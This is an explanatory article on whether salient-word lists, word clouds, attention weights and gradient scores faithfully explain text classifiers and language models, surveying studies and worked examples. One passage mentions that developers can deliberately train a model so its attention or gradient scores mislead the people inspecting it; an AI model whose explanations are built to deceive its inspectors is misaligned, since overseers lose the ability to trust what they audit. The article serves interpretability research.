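# Salient-word lists and word clouds as explanations of text classifiers

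## What is a salient-word list, and what is it used to claim?

A text classifier is a program that sorts texts into classes, such as spam and not spam, positive and negative reviews, or twenty discussion topics. Most current classifiers are neural networks. The network splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers), and computes one score per class from the vectors through layers of arithmetic. Developers train the network by adjusting this arithmetic to fit texts that people have already labelled. The trained network often works well, but it contains no readable rules such as "reviews with the word *dreadful* are negative", so nobody can look up why it sorted a text as it did.

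Salient-word lists are a common way to explain text classifiers. A researcher gives every token in a text a salience score, which measures how much the token mattered to the decision, then combines the scores from many texts and lists the highest-scoring words. A word cloud is the same list with font size showing the score. Papers on film reviews, protein chemistry and mental health all print such lists, and many conclude that the model has learned the right things. *Text Classification with Lexicon from PreAttention Mechanism* (2020) is a typical case. Its classifiers put high weights on words like "horrible", "good" and "absolutely", and the paper takes this as proof that the mechanism can learn emotional tendencies.

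### From one text to a list for a whole class

Arras, Horn and colleagues (2017), in *What is relevant in a text document?*, describe the procedure for a neural classifier. They trained a convolutional network, which slides small filters along the text, on 11,314 posts from 20 Newsgroups, a collection of internet discussions on twenty topics. Their best network classified 80.19% of 7,532 test posts correctly. To make a list for the topic *sci.space*, they ran all the test posts through the network, regardless of topic, and computed how much each word contributed to the *sci.space* score. They kept the twenty words with the highest contributions.

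A word gets onto this list if it scored very high once. Other papers combine a word's scores by different rules. *Explainable Collaborative Problem Solving Diagnosis with BERT using SHAP* (2025) averages a word's scores across utterances, separately for each class, then takes the top twenty words. *Leveraging prior knowledge for protein–protein interaction extraction with memory network* counts how often a word received the highest weight in its sequence. *Spanish-language text classification for environmental evidence synthesis using multilingual pre-trained models* ranks words by their largest score in any single text. Its top words for the positive class include *conservación* and *restauración*, but also *La* ("the") and *a* ("to").

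Many recent models split some words into pieces, which have to be rejoined to list whole words. *Explaining News Bias Detection* (2025) scores each word by adding up the scores of its pieces.

A word cloud is mostly a drawing of a word list, but its meaning depends on what the font size represents. In *Use of 4 Open-Ended Text Responses to Help Identify People at Risk*, a study of gaming disorder, the researchers deleted each word in turn from people's written answers and drew it in a size proportional to the change in the classifier's performance, so the cloud depends on the model. *Advancing Minority Stress Detection with Transformers* (2025) presents word clouds of posts with and without minority stress as one of three ways to open the model's "black box". Unless the word sizes in such clouds come from the model's scores, the clouds describe the posts, and anyone could draw them without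 training a classifier.

### Where the scores come from

Some salient-word lists use **attention weights** as salience scores. Many networks contain a step that blends the tokens' vectors into a weighted average, and a token's attention weight is its share in that average, a number between 0 and 1. The model already computes these weights, so using them takes no extra computation. However, Wiegreffe and Pinter point out in *Explaining machine learning models for natural language* that a weight belongs to the vector at a word's position, and earlier layers may already have mixed neighbouring words into that vector.

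A gradient score measures how fast the model's output changes as a token's input vector changes slightly. A related method, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), also works backwards through the network, but it divides up the class score, layer by layer, until each word has a positive or negative share. Arras and colleagues computed both for 1,165 posts. The top word was the same under both methods in 81.9% of the posts, but the top four matched in only 4.0%. The pooled top-twenty lists still looked equally good to them.

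In the **removal** method, the researcher deletes a word, runs the classifier again and records the change in its output. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, did this for three networks trained on sentences from film reviews. They scored each word by the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label (the logarithm of the probability that the model gives that label), averaged over all test sentences containing the word. For the most accurate network, the top words were "masterpiece" (104), "sweetest" (47) and "dreadful" (44). For the simplest, they were "pathetic" (8.3), "dreadful" (6.2) and "brilliant" (5.6). Only three words appear in the top ten for all three networks, though a reader would find any of the lists sensible.

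**Local substitute models** replace the classifier, for one text at a time, with a model simple enough to read. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which makes many copies of a text with random words missing and collects the classifier's output for each copy. LIME then fits a weighted sum of the words present to those outputs, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily. The weights in that sum are the salience scores.

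SHAP also produces a weighted sum, but it sets the weights using a rule from game theory. A word's score is the average change in the output when that word is added to the text, across every order in which the words could be added. Suppose a classifier gives the text "not good" a positive-sentiment score of 0.2, "good" alone 0.9, "not" alone 0.4 and an empty text 0.5. If "good" is added first, it raises the score by 0.4, and "not" then lowers it by 0.7. If "not" is added first, it lowers the score by 0.1, and "good" then lowers it by 0.2. The averages are +0.1 for "good" and −0.4 for "not". They sum to −0.3, which is the full text's score minus the empty text's.

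Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proved that among explanations of this additive form, only the game-theory rule meets three conditions. The scores must add up to the output, a missing feature must score zero, and if a model changes so that a feature contributes more, that feature's score must not fall. LIME's usual settings violate at least one of these conditions. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the length of the text, so SHAP programs estimate the average from samples or shortcuts.

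### Words from a model and words from counting

Horn, Arras and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring text datasets by visualizing relevant words*, give good reason to doubt that a word list must have come from inside the model just because it separates the classes well. To get a quick overview of a large text collection, they drew word clouds from 10,000 paragraphs of research papers on ten types of cancer. Their classifier was a linear support vector machine (SVM), which is a weighted sum of word frequencies and much simpler than a neural network. It recognised the cancer type in 95% of cases.

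They compared three ways of scoring words. The first adds up each word's tf-idf weights, which measure how often the word occurs in a text, scaled down if it occurs in most texts of the collection. The second multiplies each tf-idf weight by the classifier's weight for that word before adding, which for a linear model amounts to layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). The third compares the share of a class's paragraphs that contain a word with the share in the other classes, without using a classifier.

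Plain tf-idf ranked "patients" high in the lung cancer cloud, although the word doesn't help tell one cancer from another. The other two clouds looked more characteristic of lung cancer to Horn and colleagues, so scores from a classifier did separate the classes better than plain frequency weights. But they compared the clouds only by eye, and "patients" still ranked fairly high in the classifier's cloud because it was frequent, despite its low weight. They recommended the counting method for exploring a collection and LRP for understanding a classifier's decisions.

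A word-count baseline is a list made from word counts and labels alone, without a model. If its cloud can be as convincing as the classifier's, a convincing cloud is poor evidence about the classifier.

### Plausible and faithful

Arras and colleagues also made lists for an SVM, whose top twenty words for *sci.space* included the names "pat" and "henry". In the training data, 79.1% of the 201 occurrences of "henry" were in *sci.space* posts, which explains its place on the list. Arras and colleagues counted such words against the SVM and judged the neural network better at finding relevant words. The network's list does seem more useful for summarising a topic, but it is less clear that it better explains how its classifier works. The SVM was practically as accurate as the network (80.10%), and if it used "henry" to recognise posts about space, then "henry" belongs on its list.

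Wiegreffe and Pinter call an explanation plausible if it looks right to a person and faithful if it reflects what the model actually used. They imagine a system that predicts rain and explains its forecast by saying that the god of thunder is angry. Nobody would find this as satisfying as an account of cloud formations and air pressure. But if the system does base its forecasts on the god of thunder, that explanation is the faithful one, and the system's designer badly needs to know it.

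Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to explain an SVM that told posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on texts it had not seen in training. For one post, LIME returned "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which are scraps of message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those examples were in the atheism class. The words make no sense as an account of religion, but they revealed that the classifier would fail on any text without newsgroup headers. Somebody who accepted only plausible explanations would have missed this fault and kept the classifier.

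### One list, three claims

Researchers use the same salient-word list to support three different claims, which are about a single decision, the model, and the world. Suppose a classifier flags substance use disorder in counselling sessions, and "drink" is near the top of its list. Researchers could use the list to claim that the word "drink" raised a particular session's score, that the classifier relies on "drink" in general, or that talking about drinking is a sign of the disorder.

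The claim about a decision is the easiest to check. The test is to delete or replace the word, run the classifier again, and see whether the output changes more than it does for other words. Removal scores come close to this test. Attention weights and gradients at best predict its result, because they are computed without changing the text. A positive result holds only for that text. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, "best" was on average an important word for the most accurate network, with a score of 4.9. But the network did better with "best" erased from one negative review, which contained the phrase "the best way to hope for any chance of enjoying this film".

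As that example shows, a claim about the model also needs evidence from many texts, including the spread of the effects as well as their average. Ribeiro and colleagues warned that features that matter to a model globally may not matter in a given case, and vice versa. LIME and SHAP each explain a single prediction, and Mohammadi, Bagheri and colleagues (2025) note in *Explainability in Practice* that these explanations give a global picture only when aggregated over a whole corpus. The difficulty is worse for transformers, the current standard type of network. *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence Text Classifier for Suicidality Prediction*, a study of crisis-line chats, cautions that a token's effect on the output depends on the words around it. A claim about the model therefore needs tests of the same word in varied surroundings and a comparison with the word-count baseline.

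Researchers often support a salient-word list by reporting that a panel of experts found it sensible. In *An Artificial Intelligence-Based Detection of Comorbid Depression, Anxiety, and Substance Use Disorder*, Choi, Jo and Jeong (2026) trained a network on 1,661 Korean counselling transcripts and extracted the top SHAP words for each condition, including "depressed", "worry" and "alcohol". Three psychiatrists rated 88.7% of the top fifteen words per condition as clinically meaningful, and the paper concludes that the model learned signs of real symptoms "rather than data bias". But the psychiatrists judged whether the words were plausible, and a crude keyword-matcher would have received the same ratings. The network's errors hint that it may be matching keywords too. It flagged 529 sessions for addiction and was wrong about 148 of them, and Choi and colleagues suspect that it overreacts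 to "drink" and "game" when a client mentions them in passing.

The claim about the world needs evidence that work on the model cannot produce. The labels have to record the condition itself. Psychologists labelled the Korean sessions from the transcripts and the clients' stated complaints, without a formal diagnosis, so a client who talked about craving alcohol was likely to get the addiction label because of that talk. The texts also must not have been selected by the words in question. Bouktif, Khanday and Ouni (2025), in *Explainable Predictive Model for Suicidal Ideation During COVID-19*, used LIME and SHAP to find keywords that "trigger suicidal ideation" in Reddit posts. They had filtered the posts with keywords such as "COVID", "lockdown" and "quarantine", keeping 3,154 of 348,110. "Covid" was among the top terms, and they read it as a sign of the pandemic's effect on suicidal thinking.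 But a search for "COVID" returns posts that mention it whether or not the pandemic had any such effect.

A correctly computed score cannot always describe both what a model uses and how features relate in the world. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) shows this for SHAP, using tabular data rather than text. SHAP has to replace the value of a missing feature. It can draw the replacement independently of the other features, or draw one that usually occurs with them. Chen and colleagues fitted a linear model that predicted death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, but not body mass index. With independent replacements, body mass index scored zero, which correctly describes the model. With replacements that respected the correlations, it received some of the credit because it is correlated with features the model did use.

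Either answer can be right, depending on what the scores are for. When Chen and colleagues simulated a drug response that depended on 40 out of 1,000 genes, scores that accounted for correlations identified more of those 40 genes. But scores that treated features as independent were far better at finding the changes that would most reduce a loan applicant's predicted risk of default. The same choice arises with words that tend to occur together. If a classifier uses "covid" but not "lockdown", a list that describes the classifier should leave "lockdown" out, while a list that describes the posts should probably keep it.

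## Does a high attention weight mean that the classifier used the word?

A high attention weight means that a word's vector made up a large share of an average. Whether the word mattered to the decision also depends on what that vector contains, which the weight doesn't measure.

For the simplest kind of classifier with attention, the arithmetic is short. The network has a vector hᵢ for each word i. It gives each vector a raw score eᵢ, which can be any number, and turns the raw scores into attention weights with a function called the softmax:

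aᵢ = exp(eᵢ) / Σₖ exp(eₖ)

The exponential makes every weight positive, and dividing by the sum makes the weights add up to 1. The network then blends the word vectors into one vector h for the whole text, and a linear output layer turns h into a single number s:

h = Σᵢ aᵢ hᵢ

s = w · h = Σᵢ aᵢ (w · hᵢ)

Here w is a vector that the network learned in training, and the dot means multiplying two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products. The classifier labels the text positive if s is above zero and negative otherwise. Each word adds its attention weight times w · hᵢ to s. *Understanding Attention for Text Classification* (Sun and Lu, 2020) calls w · hᵢ the word's polarity score.

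Suppose that a review contains only the words "the" and "awful", with these values:

| Word | Attention weight | Polarity score | Contribution to the output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| the | 0.7 | +0.1 | +0.07 |
| awful | 0.3 | −4 | −1.2 |

The output is −1.13, so the classifier labels the review negative, and "awful" is the reason. A list made from the attention weights would put "the" first. It also would not show that the two words push the output in opposite directions, since attention weights are never negative. If "awful" were replaced with "superb", which has a polarity score of +4, the weights could be the same.

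Removing "awful" from this example leaves "the" with a weight of 1, which changes the output from −1.13 to +0.1 and flips the decision. Removing "the" gives "awful" all the weight and changes the output even more, from −1.13 to −4. So "the" did affect the output, by taking up weight that "awful" would otherwise have had. Hardly anyone who saw "the" at the top of a list would interpret it that way.

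### The vector is more than the word

In the example, each vector described only one word. In most classifiers, each vector also contains information about the surrounding words, because an earlier part of the network, the encoder, has mixed it in. The early studies of attention mostly used an encoder called a BiLSTM. It reads the text once from left to right and once from right to left, updating a running summary at each word. The vector at a word's position consists of the two summaries at that point. In "not awful at all", the vector at "all" may contain as much information about the phrase's sentiment as the vector at "awful".

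In *The elephant in the interpretability room*, Bastings and Filippova (2020) object to attention as a salience score mainly because the encoder mixes information across positions. Mixing can make the weights irrelevant. If it leaves every position with a polarity score of about −4, the output is about −4 whatever the weights are, because they sum to 1. Bastings and Filippova describe work by Mohankumar and colleagues, who found that the vectors inside such encoders tend to resemble one another. When Mohankumar and colleagues trained the network to keep its vectors distinct, erasing highly weighted vectors flipped the decision more easily.

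### The debate of 2019

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if attention weights explain predictions faithfully, they should rank words roughly as other measures of importance do, and different weights should lead to different predictions. They tested both expectations on BiLSTM classifiers trained for seven binary tasks, with texts including film reviews, news articles and hospital discharge notes. They also tested them on question answering and on judging whether one sentence follows from another.

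"Attention is not Explanation" ranked the words in each test text by attention weight, by gradient score, and by how much removing the word changed the output. It compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings score 1 and unrelated rankings score about 0.

On full-length film reviews, the average tau between attention and gradients was 0.37, which means they ordered roughly 68% of word pairs the same way, compared with 50% by chance. Attention and leave-one-out scores agreed slightly less, with an average of about 0.3. On posts about hockey and baseball, attention and gradients were almost unrelated, with averages of 0.08 and 0.13 for the two classes. When Jain and Wallace replaced the BiLSTM with an encoder that processes each word separately, the averages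 for attention and gradients rose to between 0.65 and 0.81 on the classification tasks, as one would expect if context mixing is the main problem.

Jain and Wallace acknowledge a weakness in this comparison. A long text contains many words that barely affect the prediction, and their more or less random order could lower tau. They reply that the same noise should affect the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out scores, but those two agreed considerably better with each other than attention did with either. Still, the rankings might match well for the top few words and poorly for the rest. A salient-word list uses only the top words, so the low correlations do not show whether such a list would be wrong.

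The second test kept the word vectors fixed and shuffled the attention weights among them, 100 times per text. In many texts the output hardly changed, even when one word had held most of the weight. One example is a negative film review in which "waste" stood out. The median change after shuffling was 0.006, on an output scale from 0 to 1.

They then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the original ones while changing the output by no more than 0.01. For the same review, they found weights that emphasised "was" instead of "waste" but gave practically the same prediction. A heatmap of either set would look like an explanation, but at most one could show which word was responsible for the prediction.

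The diabetes task was an exception. When the classifier labeled a patient as diabetic from a discharge note, shuffling the attention weights changed its output a lot, and it was hard to find very different weights that gave the same output. Jain and Wallace suspect that a few words in those notes are near-certain signs of the diagnosis. An attention list for that class would probably contain words that the classifier depends on.

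#### Zeroing weights until the decision flips

Serrano and Smith (2019) applied a less demanding test in *Is Attention Interpretable?*. They asked only whether attention identifies the vectors that matter to the rest of the network, not which words those vectors represent. Their classifiers sorted Yahoo questions into ten topics and predicted the ratings of film, product and business reviews.

The first test was to set the highest attention weight in a text to zero, rescale the others to sum to 1, and run the output layer again. This usually changed the output more than zeroing a random weight, which suggests that high weights do indicate what the classifier used. But in networks that assign their final weights to whole sentences, typically ten or fewer per text, removing the sentence with the highest weight usually did not change the decision. This may be partly because texts repeat information.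 A question about sport can mention sport in several sentences, any one of which would be enough to classify it.

A test with many weights gets around this redundancy. Serrano and Smith zeroed the weights one after another, starting from the top, until the decision flipped. A good ranking should get there quickly. They compared attention with a random order, with the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight, and with that gradient multiplied by the weight. (In the two-word example above, the gradient corresponds to the polarity score and the product to the contribution.)

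The attention order often flipped the decision sooner than the random order did. But for each of the 16 networks with an encoder, the gradient order flipped it sooner than the attention order in at least 1.6 times as many texts as the reverse.

The encoder made a large difference here too. Some of the networks read the whole text with a recurrent encoder and then weighted individual words. Their decisions often didn't change until Serrano and Smith had removed a very large share of the vectors, even though texts ran to a hundred words or more and only a few words had sizeable weights. Decisions flipped much earlier with an encoder that mixes in only the two nearest words on either side. They flipped earlier still with no encoder, and attention then ranked the vectors about as well as the gradient did, or better.

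#### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but not the conclusion from the swapped weights. Jain and Wallace had adjusted the weights separately for each text, without a network that would produce them. An average film review in their data has 179 words, so the search could vary 179 weights while keeping only one output steady, and its success is unsurprising. Wiegreffe and Pinter also thought it too strict to demand that an explanation be the only possible one. They proposed four tests for deciding whether attention is worth examining on a given dataset.

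"Attention is not not Explanation" reports a simple test, which gives every word the same weight and trains the classifier again. Performance is measured by F1, which combines the share of flagged texts that were flagged correctly with the share of texts the classifier should have flagged that it did flag. F1 fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 on business and world news, and from 0.942 to 0.934 on hockey and baseball. These classifiers barely need attention, so a list of their attention weights describes a part that could be removed with little loss in performance. The diabetes classifier's F1 fell more, from 0.775 to 0.706.

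Next, they trained the same network eight times from different random starting values. On single sentences from film reviews, the attention weights were similar each time. On notes on patients without diabetes, they varied so much between runs that Jain and Wallace's alternative weights no longer looked unusual. This variation answers one objection to attention, but it is a problem for word lists, because a developer who retrained the model could get a different one.

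The third test used a small network that processes each word without context and takes its attention weights from outside. If the BiLSTM's weights were arbitrary, they should not help this network. The table shows the network's F1 on four datasets with different attention weights.

| Weights supplied | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film-review sentences | Full film reviews |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
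| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the small network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Taken from the BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Taken from a network trained to disagree | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On all four datasets, the small network predicted labels better with the BiLSTM's weights than with weights it learned itself, although the margin on film-review sentences is tiny. So the BiLSTM's weights tend to be high for words that are informative about the label. This is good evidence that a list of those words describes the texts, but weaker evidence about how the BiLSTM classifies them, because a different network made these predictions.

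The last row of the table shows the fourth test, in which Wiegreffe and Pinter took a step they had found missing from the earlier study. They trained a whole network to give the same outputs as the original while keeping its attention weights as different as possible. When the training put moderate emphasis on this difference, the new networks matched the original F1 scores almost exactly, reaching 0.775 on diabetes and 0.906 on full film reviews. The distance between old and new weights averaged at least 0.4, on a measure that cannot exceed about 0.69. The new weights were less extreme than those Jain and Wallace had found. When Wiegreffe and Pinter increased the emphasis on difference, the resulting weights were poor guides for the small network on every dataset except anaemia.

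The two papers agree more than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter write that the existence of such networks should give pause to anyone who treats attention as the "one true, faithful interpretation" of a model. Their defence of attention holds for people who want a plausible explanation, or a hint about which words carry information. But on the evidence of either paper, a word's attention weight is not enough to show that the classifier relied on it.

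Developers can also deliberately train a model so that its attention or gradient scores mislead the people who inspect them. Bastings and Filippova cite a demonstration of this for attention.

### When attention does land on the telling words

Many attention lists still look sensible, with words like "horrible" near the top. Sun and Lu explained why by working out how training changes attention and polarity together. They analysed a network without an encoder, where a word's vector, raw attention score and polarity score are the same in every text.

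As a word's raw score rises, the output changes at a rate of aᵢ(sᵢ − s), where sᵢ is the word's polarity score and s is the output for the whole text. For "awful" in the two-word review, this is 0.3 × (−4 + 1.13), or about −0.86. For "the" it is +0.86. If the review is labeled negative, training pushes the output down, so it raises the raw score of "awful" and lowers that of "the". Over many texts, this gives high attention to words that occur mainly in one class. Words equally common in both classes gain little attention or polarity.

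A side effect of training can undermine this. The network computes both scores from the same word vector, multiplying it by w to get the polarity score and by another learned vector, v, to get the raw attention score, which it then divides by a constant λ that the developer chooses. Training moves the vectors of positive words in the direction of w and those of negative words in the opposite direction. If v points partly in the direction of w, this movement also raises the attention of positive words and lowers that of negative ones. If v points partly against w, the reverse happens. The larger λ is, the more this side effect dominates.

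Sun and Lu checked the analysis on film-review sentences. They counted a word as positive if it occurred more than five times in positive texts and at least three times as often there as in negative ones, and defined negative words the same way. With λ at 10, positive and negative words generally had higher raw attention scores than neutral words, but with λ at 100, positive words scored below neutral ones. Accuracy fell only from 82.2% to 81.2%, because a large λ makes the weights almost equal, so the classification depends mainly on the polarity scores. A researcher who printed the top attention words of the network with λ at 100 would find few positive words and might conclude that the classifier had only learned to recognize negative reviews.

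They also found neutral words with surprisingly large weights. For example, all three words in the text "is this progress" had low raw scores. The softmax makes the weights sum to one however low the scores are, and "progress" received the largest weight because its score was the highest of the three.

In a network this simple, multiplying each word's attention weight by its polarity score gives the word's exact contribution, so there is no need to rely on attention alone. No equally simple calculation works for transformers.

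### Transformers and attention sinks

The classifiers in the 2019 debate had one attention step and therefore one weight per word. A transformer has many layers, each with several attention steps, called heads, that run side by side. Within a head, each token gets its own weighted average of the tokens, so a text of 100 tokens can produce up to 10,000 weights per head. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) lists 12 layers with 12 heads each for the small version of GPT-2, or 144 heads in total. The three-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-3.2, a newer but still small model, has 672.

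To get one number per word, a researcher has to pick a layer and a head, or average over all of them, and different choices can produce different lists. Context mixing also gets worse after the first layer, because each later layer works with vectors that earlier layers have already blended. Each layer also adds a token's old vector to the new one, so information about a word can pass through the network by a route that the attention weights do not measure.

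Much of the weight goes to markers and punctuation rather than words. BERT, a widely used transformer for classification, adds a marker to the start of each text and a separator to the end. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, reports that heads in BERT's early layers often put their weight on the start marker, those in the middle layers on the separator, and those in the deep layers on punctuation such as full stops.

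Researchers call a token an attention sink if it gets a very large attention weight but carries very little information. In large language models, the sink is usually the first token, which often gets the highest weight in 98% of heads. Su and colleagues describe one method that counts a token as a sink only if it gets more than 1,000 times the average token's attention.

A common explanation is that the softmax makes a head's weights sum to 1 even when the text doesn't contain what the head may specialise in, so the head puts the weight on a token that has little effect on its output. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) supports this explanation. The first token becomes a sink even if it is an ordinary word, and the vector that it adds to the average is much smaller than those of other tokens. A large weight times a small vector can be a small contribution, as with "the"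 in the two-word review.

Another account, from Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, is that sinks keep the network from mixing its tokens too thoroughly. *BOS Summary* (2026) refers to recent evidence that a sink can carry structured information about the whole input. On any of these accounts, a high weight on the first token is weak evidence that the model relied on that word.

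Researchers who make word lists can drop the markers, but the remaining weights may then be misleading. Suppose that a head gives 0.90 to the start marker, 0.06 to "film" and 0.04 to "awful". If a researcher removes the marker and rescales the rest to sum to 1, "film" gets 0.6 and "awful" gets 0.4. The display now suggests that the head divided its attention between the two words, with more on "film", when it may have been doing almost nothing.

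Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, went back to the problem in the two-word example and worked out a version for transformers. A token's contribution to a layer's output is the product of three factors:

contribution = attention weight × relative size of the token's vector × cosine

The relative size is the length of the vector that the token adds, divided by the length of the layer's output vector. The cosine is 1 if the two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The contributions can be negative, and they sum to 1 across all tokens and heads.

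In the language model LLaMA-3.1-8B, attention weights alone explained 5.5% of the variation in these contributions. Leaving out the first token raised the figure to 44.9%, and multiplying the weight by the cosine raised it to 83.4%. So even without the first token, the weights left more than half of the variation unexplained, and direction explained most of the remainder.

Cunningham and Cirone then tested whether the new measure finds tokens that matter. They erased the vectors of the top-ranked tokens at every layer and measured how much worse four models of seven to eight billion parameters became at predicting text. They left sink tokens intact because erasing them does so much damage that it would have hidden the differences between the rankings. Of the four rankings they tested, the new measure did best, raw attention did worst, and weights multiplied by vector size fell in between.

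Cunningham and Cirone also found that the sink has more effect than the parking explanation implies. Its vector tends to point away from those of the other tokens, so it cancels part of what they add, which is a larger version of the effect that "the" had on "awful". Shrinking the sink's vector towards zero made the model's predictions steadily worse.

Cunningham and Cirone studied the output of single layers and tested text prediction and question answering, so their results don't measure how much a word contributes to a class score. But a transformer classifier uses the same attention step, and they expect their measure to carry over to models like BERT. A list of raw attention weights from such a classifier leaves out two of the three factors.

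### Tests on current language models

Many people now ask a language model to classify a text instead of training a classifier. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) tested attention in this setting with seven models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The models classified the sentiment of short and long film reviews and the topic of news articles, and judged whether one sentence follows from another. Basu and Chakraborty averaged each token's attention over all layers and heads, kept the top 20% of tokens and deleted the rest.

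They scored the result by measuring how far the model's confidence in its original answer stayed above its confidence when the text was empty. In their example, a model is 0.78 confident that "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" is positive, and 0.50 confident when the text is empty. With only "gorgeous" and "seductive" left, it is 0.72 confident, so those two words preserve (0.72 − 0.50) / (0.78 − 0.50), or 79%, of the increase in confidence that the full text produced.

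A high percentage may mean only that almost any set of words would produce one. So Basu and Chakraborty also drew 50 random sets of tokens from each text, each the same size as the attention set, and counted how often the attention set kept more of the signal than the random set. They call attention scores faithful if this happens in more than 60% of the comparisons.

Attention passed in 16 of the 28 combinations of model and task, and did worse than random in four. It did best on long film reviews with Qwen 2.5, where it won 94.9% of the contests, compared with 47.5% on news topics with Llama 3.1. This record is better than one might expect from the 2019 debate, but nobody can assume an attention list is good without testing it on the same model and task.

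The result also depends on details that have little to do with attention. When Basu and Chakraborty replaced the unwanted tokens with tokens from other texts instead of deleting them, attention's win rate for Llama 3.2 on the sentence-pair task fell from 86.4% to 42.6%. The win rate also varied with the wording of the prompt. For GPT-2 on short film reviews, it was 72.7% with one prompt and 43.4% with a shorter one.

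The results were worse for BERT. Basu and Chakraborty checked in each text whether the attention words beat random words by a statistically significant margin. The attention words did so in 33.2% of long film reviews and in none of the texts from the other four datasets. Significance is hard to reach on short texts, where a fifth of the tokens is only a few words, but two of those four datasets consist of questions about longer passages.

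*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studies a different task, in which a language model is told not to use a certain word. In the cases where the model was under the most pressure to say the word, its average attention to the forbidden word in the instruction was almost the same whether it used the word (0.011) or avoided it (0.012). Average attention to "Do not" was 0.006 in both cases. The paper calls attention a "routing" signal, meaning that it shows where information could flow from but not what the model does with it.

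### What attention could explain

Bastings and Filippova thought that the 2019 debate had skipped the question of why one would use attention when other methods were available. Most of the papers were about finding which input words mattered most to a prediction, for the benefit of the model's developers. Methods such as gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation and removal exist for exactly that purpose, and they follow the computation all the way from the words to the output. Gradients take one line of code and one extra pass through the network, so convenience is hardly an argument for attention. And since Jain and Wallace judged attention by how well it agreed with gradients, one could just as well use the gradients.

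Bastings and Filippova still see good uses for attention weights. Researchers have to look at them to learn what a particular head in a transformer does. Bastings and Filippova also cite work by Vashishth and colleagues, which found that giving all words equal weight seriously damages translation, while even random weights do very little damage to text classification. Salient-word lists therefore use attention in the kind of task where it matters least.

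However, switching to other scores, as they advise, can be risky. In Basu and Chakraborty's deletion test, gradient scores did worse than random words in 14 of the 28 combinations, while attention did so in four.

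## Do gradient scores give a more reliable list?

Gradient scores avoid the main weakness of attention weights because they reflect everything the network does between the input words and the output. But "gradient score" covers several calculations, and two of them can rank the words of the same text quite differently.

All of them start from the same quantity. A classifier represents token i by an input vector xᵢ, which has 768 entries in the standard version of BERT. If f is the model's score for one class, the gradient gᵢ is a vector of the same length. Each of its entries is the rate at which f changes as the matching entry of xᵢ changes. A word list needs one number per token, so researchers have to reduce gᵢ to a single number, usually in one of these ways:

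gradient norm = ‖gᵢ‖

gradient times input = gᵢ · xᵢ

Integrated Gradients = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) · (average of gᵢ along a straight path from x′ to x)

The gradient norm is the length of gᵢ. It measures sensitivity, meaning the fastest rate at which the output can change when the token's vector moves a tiny distance in any direction. It is never negative, so it doesn't show whether the token counts for or against the class. The direction that changes the output fastest may not lead to the vector of any real word.

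Gradient times input is a signed score that estimates how much f would fall if the token's vector shrank to zero, assuming the gradient stays constant as it shrinks. The gradient is constant in a linear model, where the score is the coefficient times the value, but it usually changes in a neural network, so the estimate can be far off.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced Integrated Gradients in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* to avoid this problem. The researcher picks a reference input x′ that stands for the absence of information, such as a text whose vectors are all zero. A program then moves from the reference to the real text x in small equal steps, computes the gradient at each step, averages the gradients and multiplies the average by the difference between x and x′. The resulting scores can be positive or negative. They add up to f(x) − f(x′), the difference between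 the model's outputs for the text and the reference, so each score is a share of that difference. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of f(x) − f(x′), and they advise developers to check this.

Sundararajan and colleagues derived integrated gradients from two requirements. First, if a text differs from the reference input in one feature and the output also differs, that feature must get a nonzero score. Plain gradients fail this requirement whenever the output has levelled off. Second, if two networks give the same output for every input, their scores must be the same. Sundararajan and colleagues constructed two such networks for which layer-wise relevance propagation gives different scores.

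"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" applies Integrated Gradients to a network that predicts what type of answer a question requires. The highlighted words mostly matched rules that people already used, such as "how many" for a number. But in "did charles oakley play more minutes than robert parish?", the method highlighted "charles" as a trigger for a yes/no answer. The method can therefore turn up suspicious cues that people would be unlikely to guess. A developer could test this one by swapping in other names and seeing whether the prediction changes.

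### Two words that do the same job

Suppose a review contains both "dreadful" and "awful", and either word alone is enough for a classifier to label it negative. Let x₁ and x₂ be 1 if the words are present and 0 if they are absent, and let the score for the negative class be

f = 1 − (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂)

The score f is 0 with neither word and 1 with one or both. Its gradient with respect to x₁ is 1 − x₂, which is zero when "awful" is present. Likewise, the gradient with respect to x₂ is zero when the other word is present. When a text contains both words, both gradients are therefore zero, and so is gradient times input. Deleting either word alone doesn't change the score, because the other keeps it at 1. A list made by any of these methods would leave out the only two words the classifier used.

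Integrated Gradients starts from a text with neither word and brings both in gradually. When both are at a fraction α of their full value, the rate for each is 1 − α. This rate falls steadily from 1 to 0 along the path and averages 0.5, so each word scores 0.5. The scores add up to 1, as they should.

Deleting either word alone changes the classifier's output by 0 and deleting both changes it by 1, so no deletion changes it by 0.5. The 0.5 comes from a rule for sharing credit, and it does not mean that the classifier would be half as sure without "awful."

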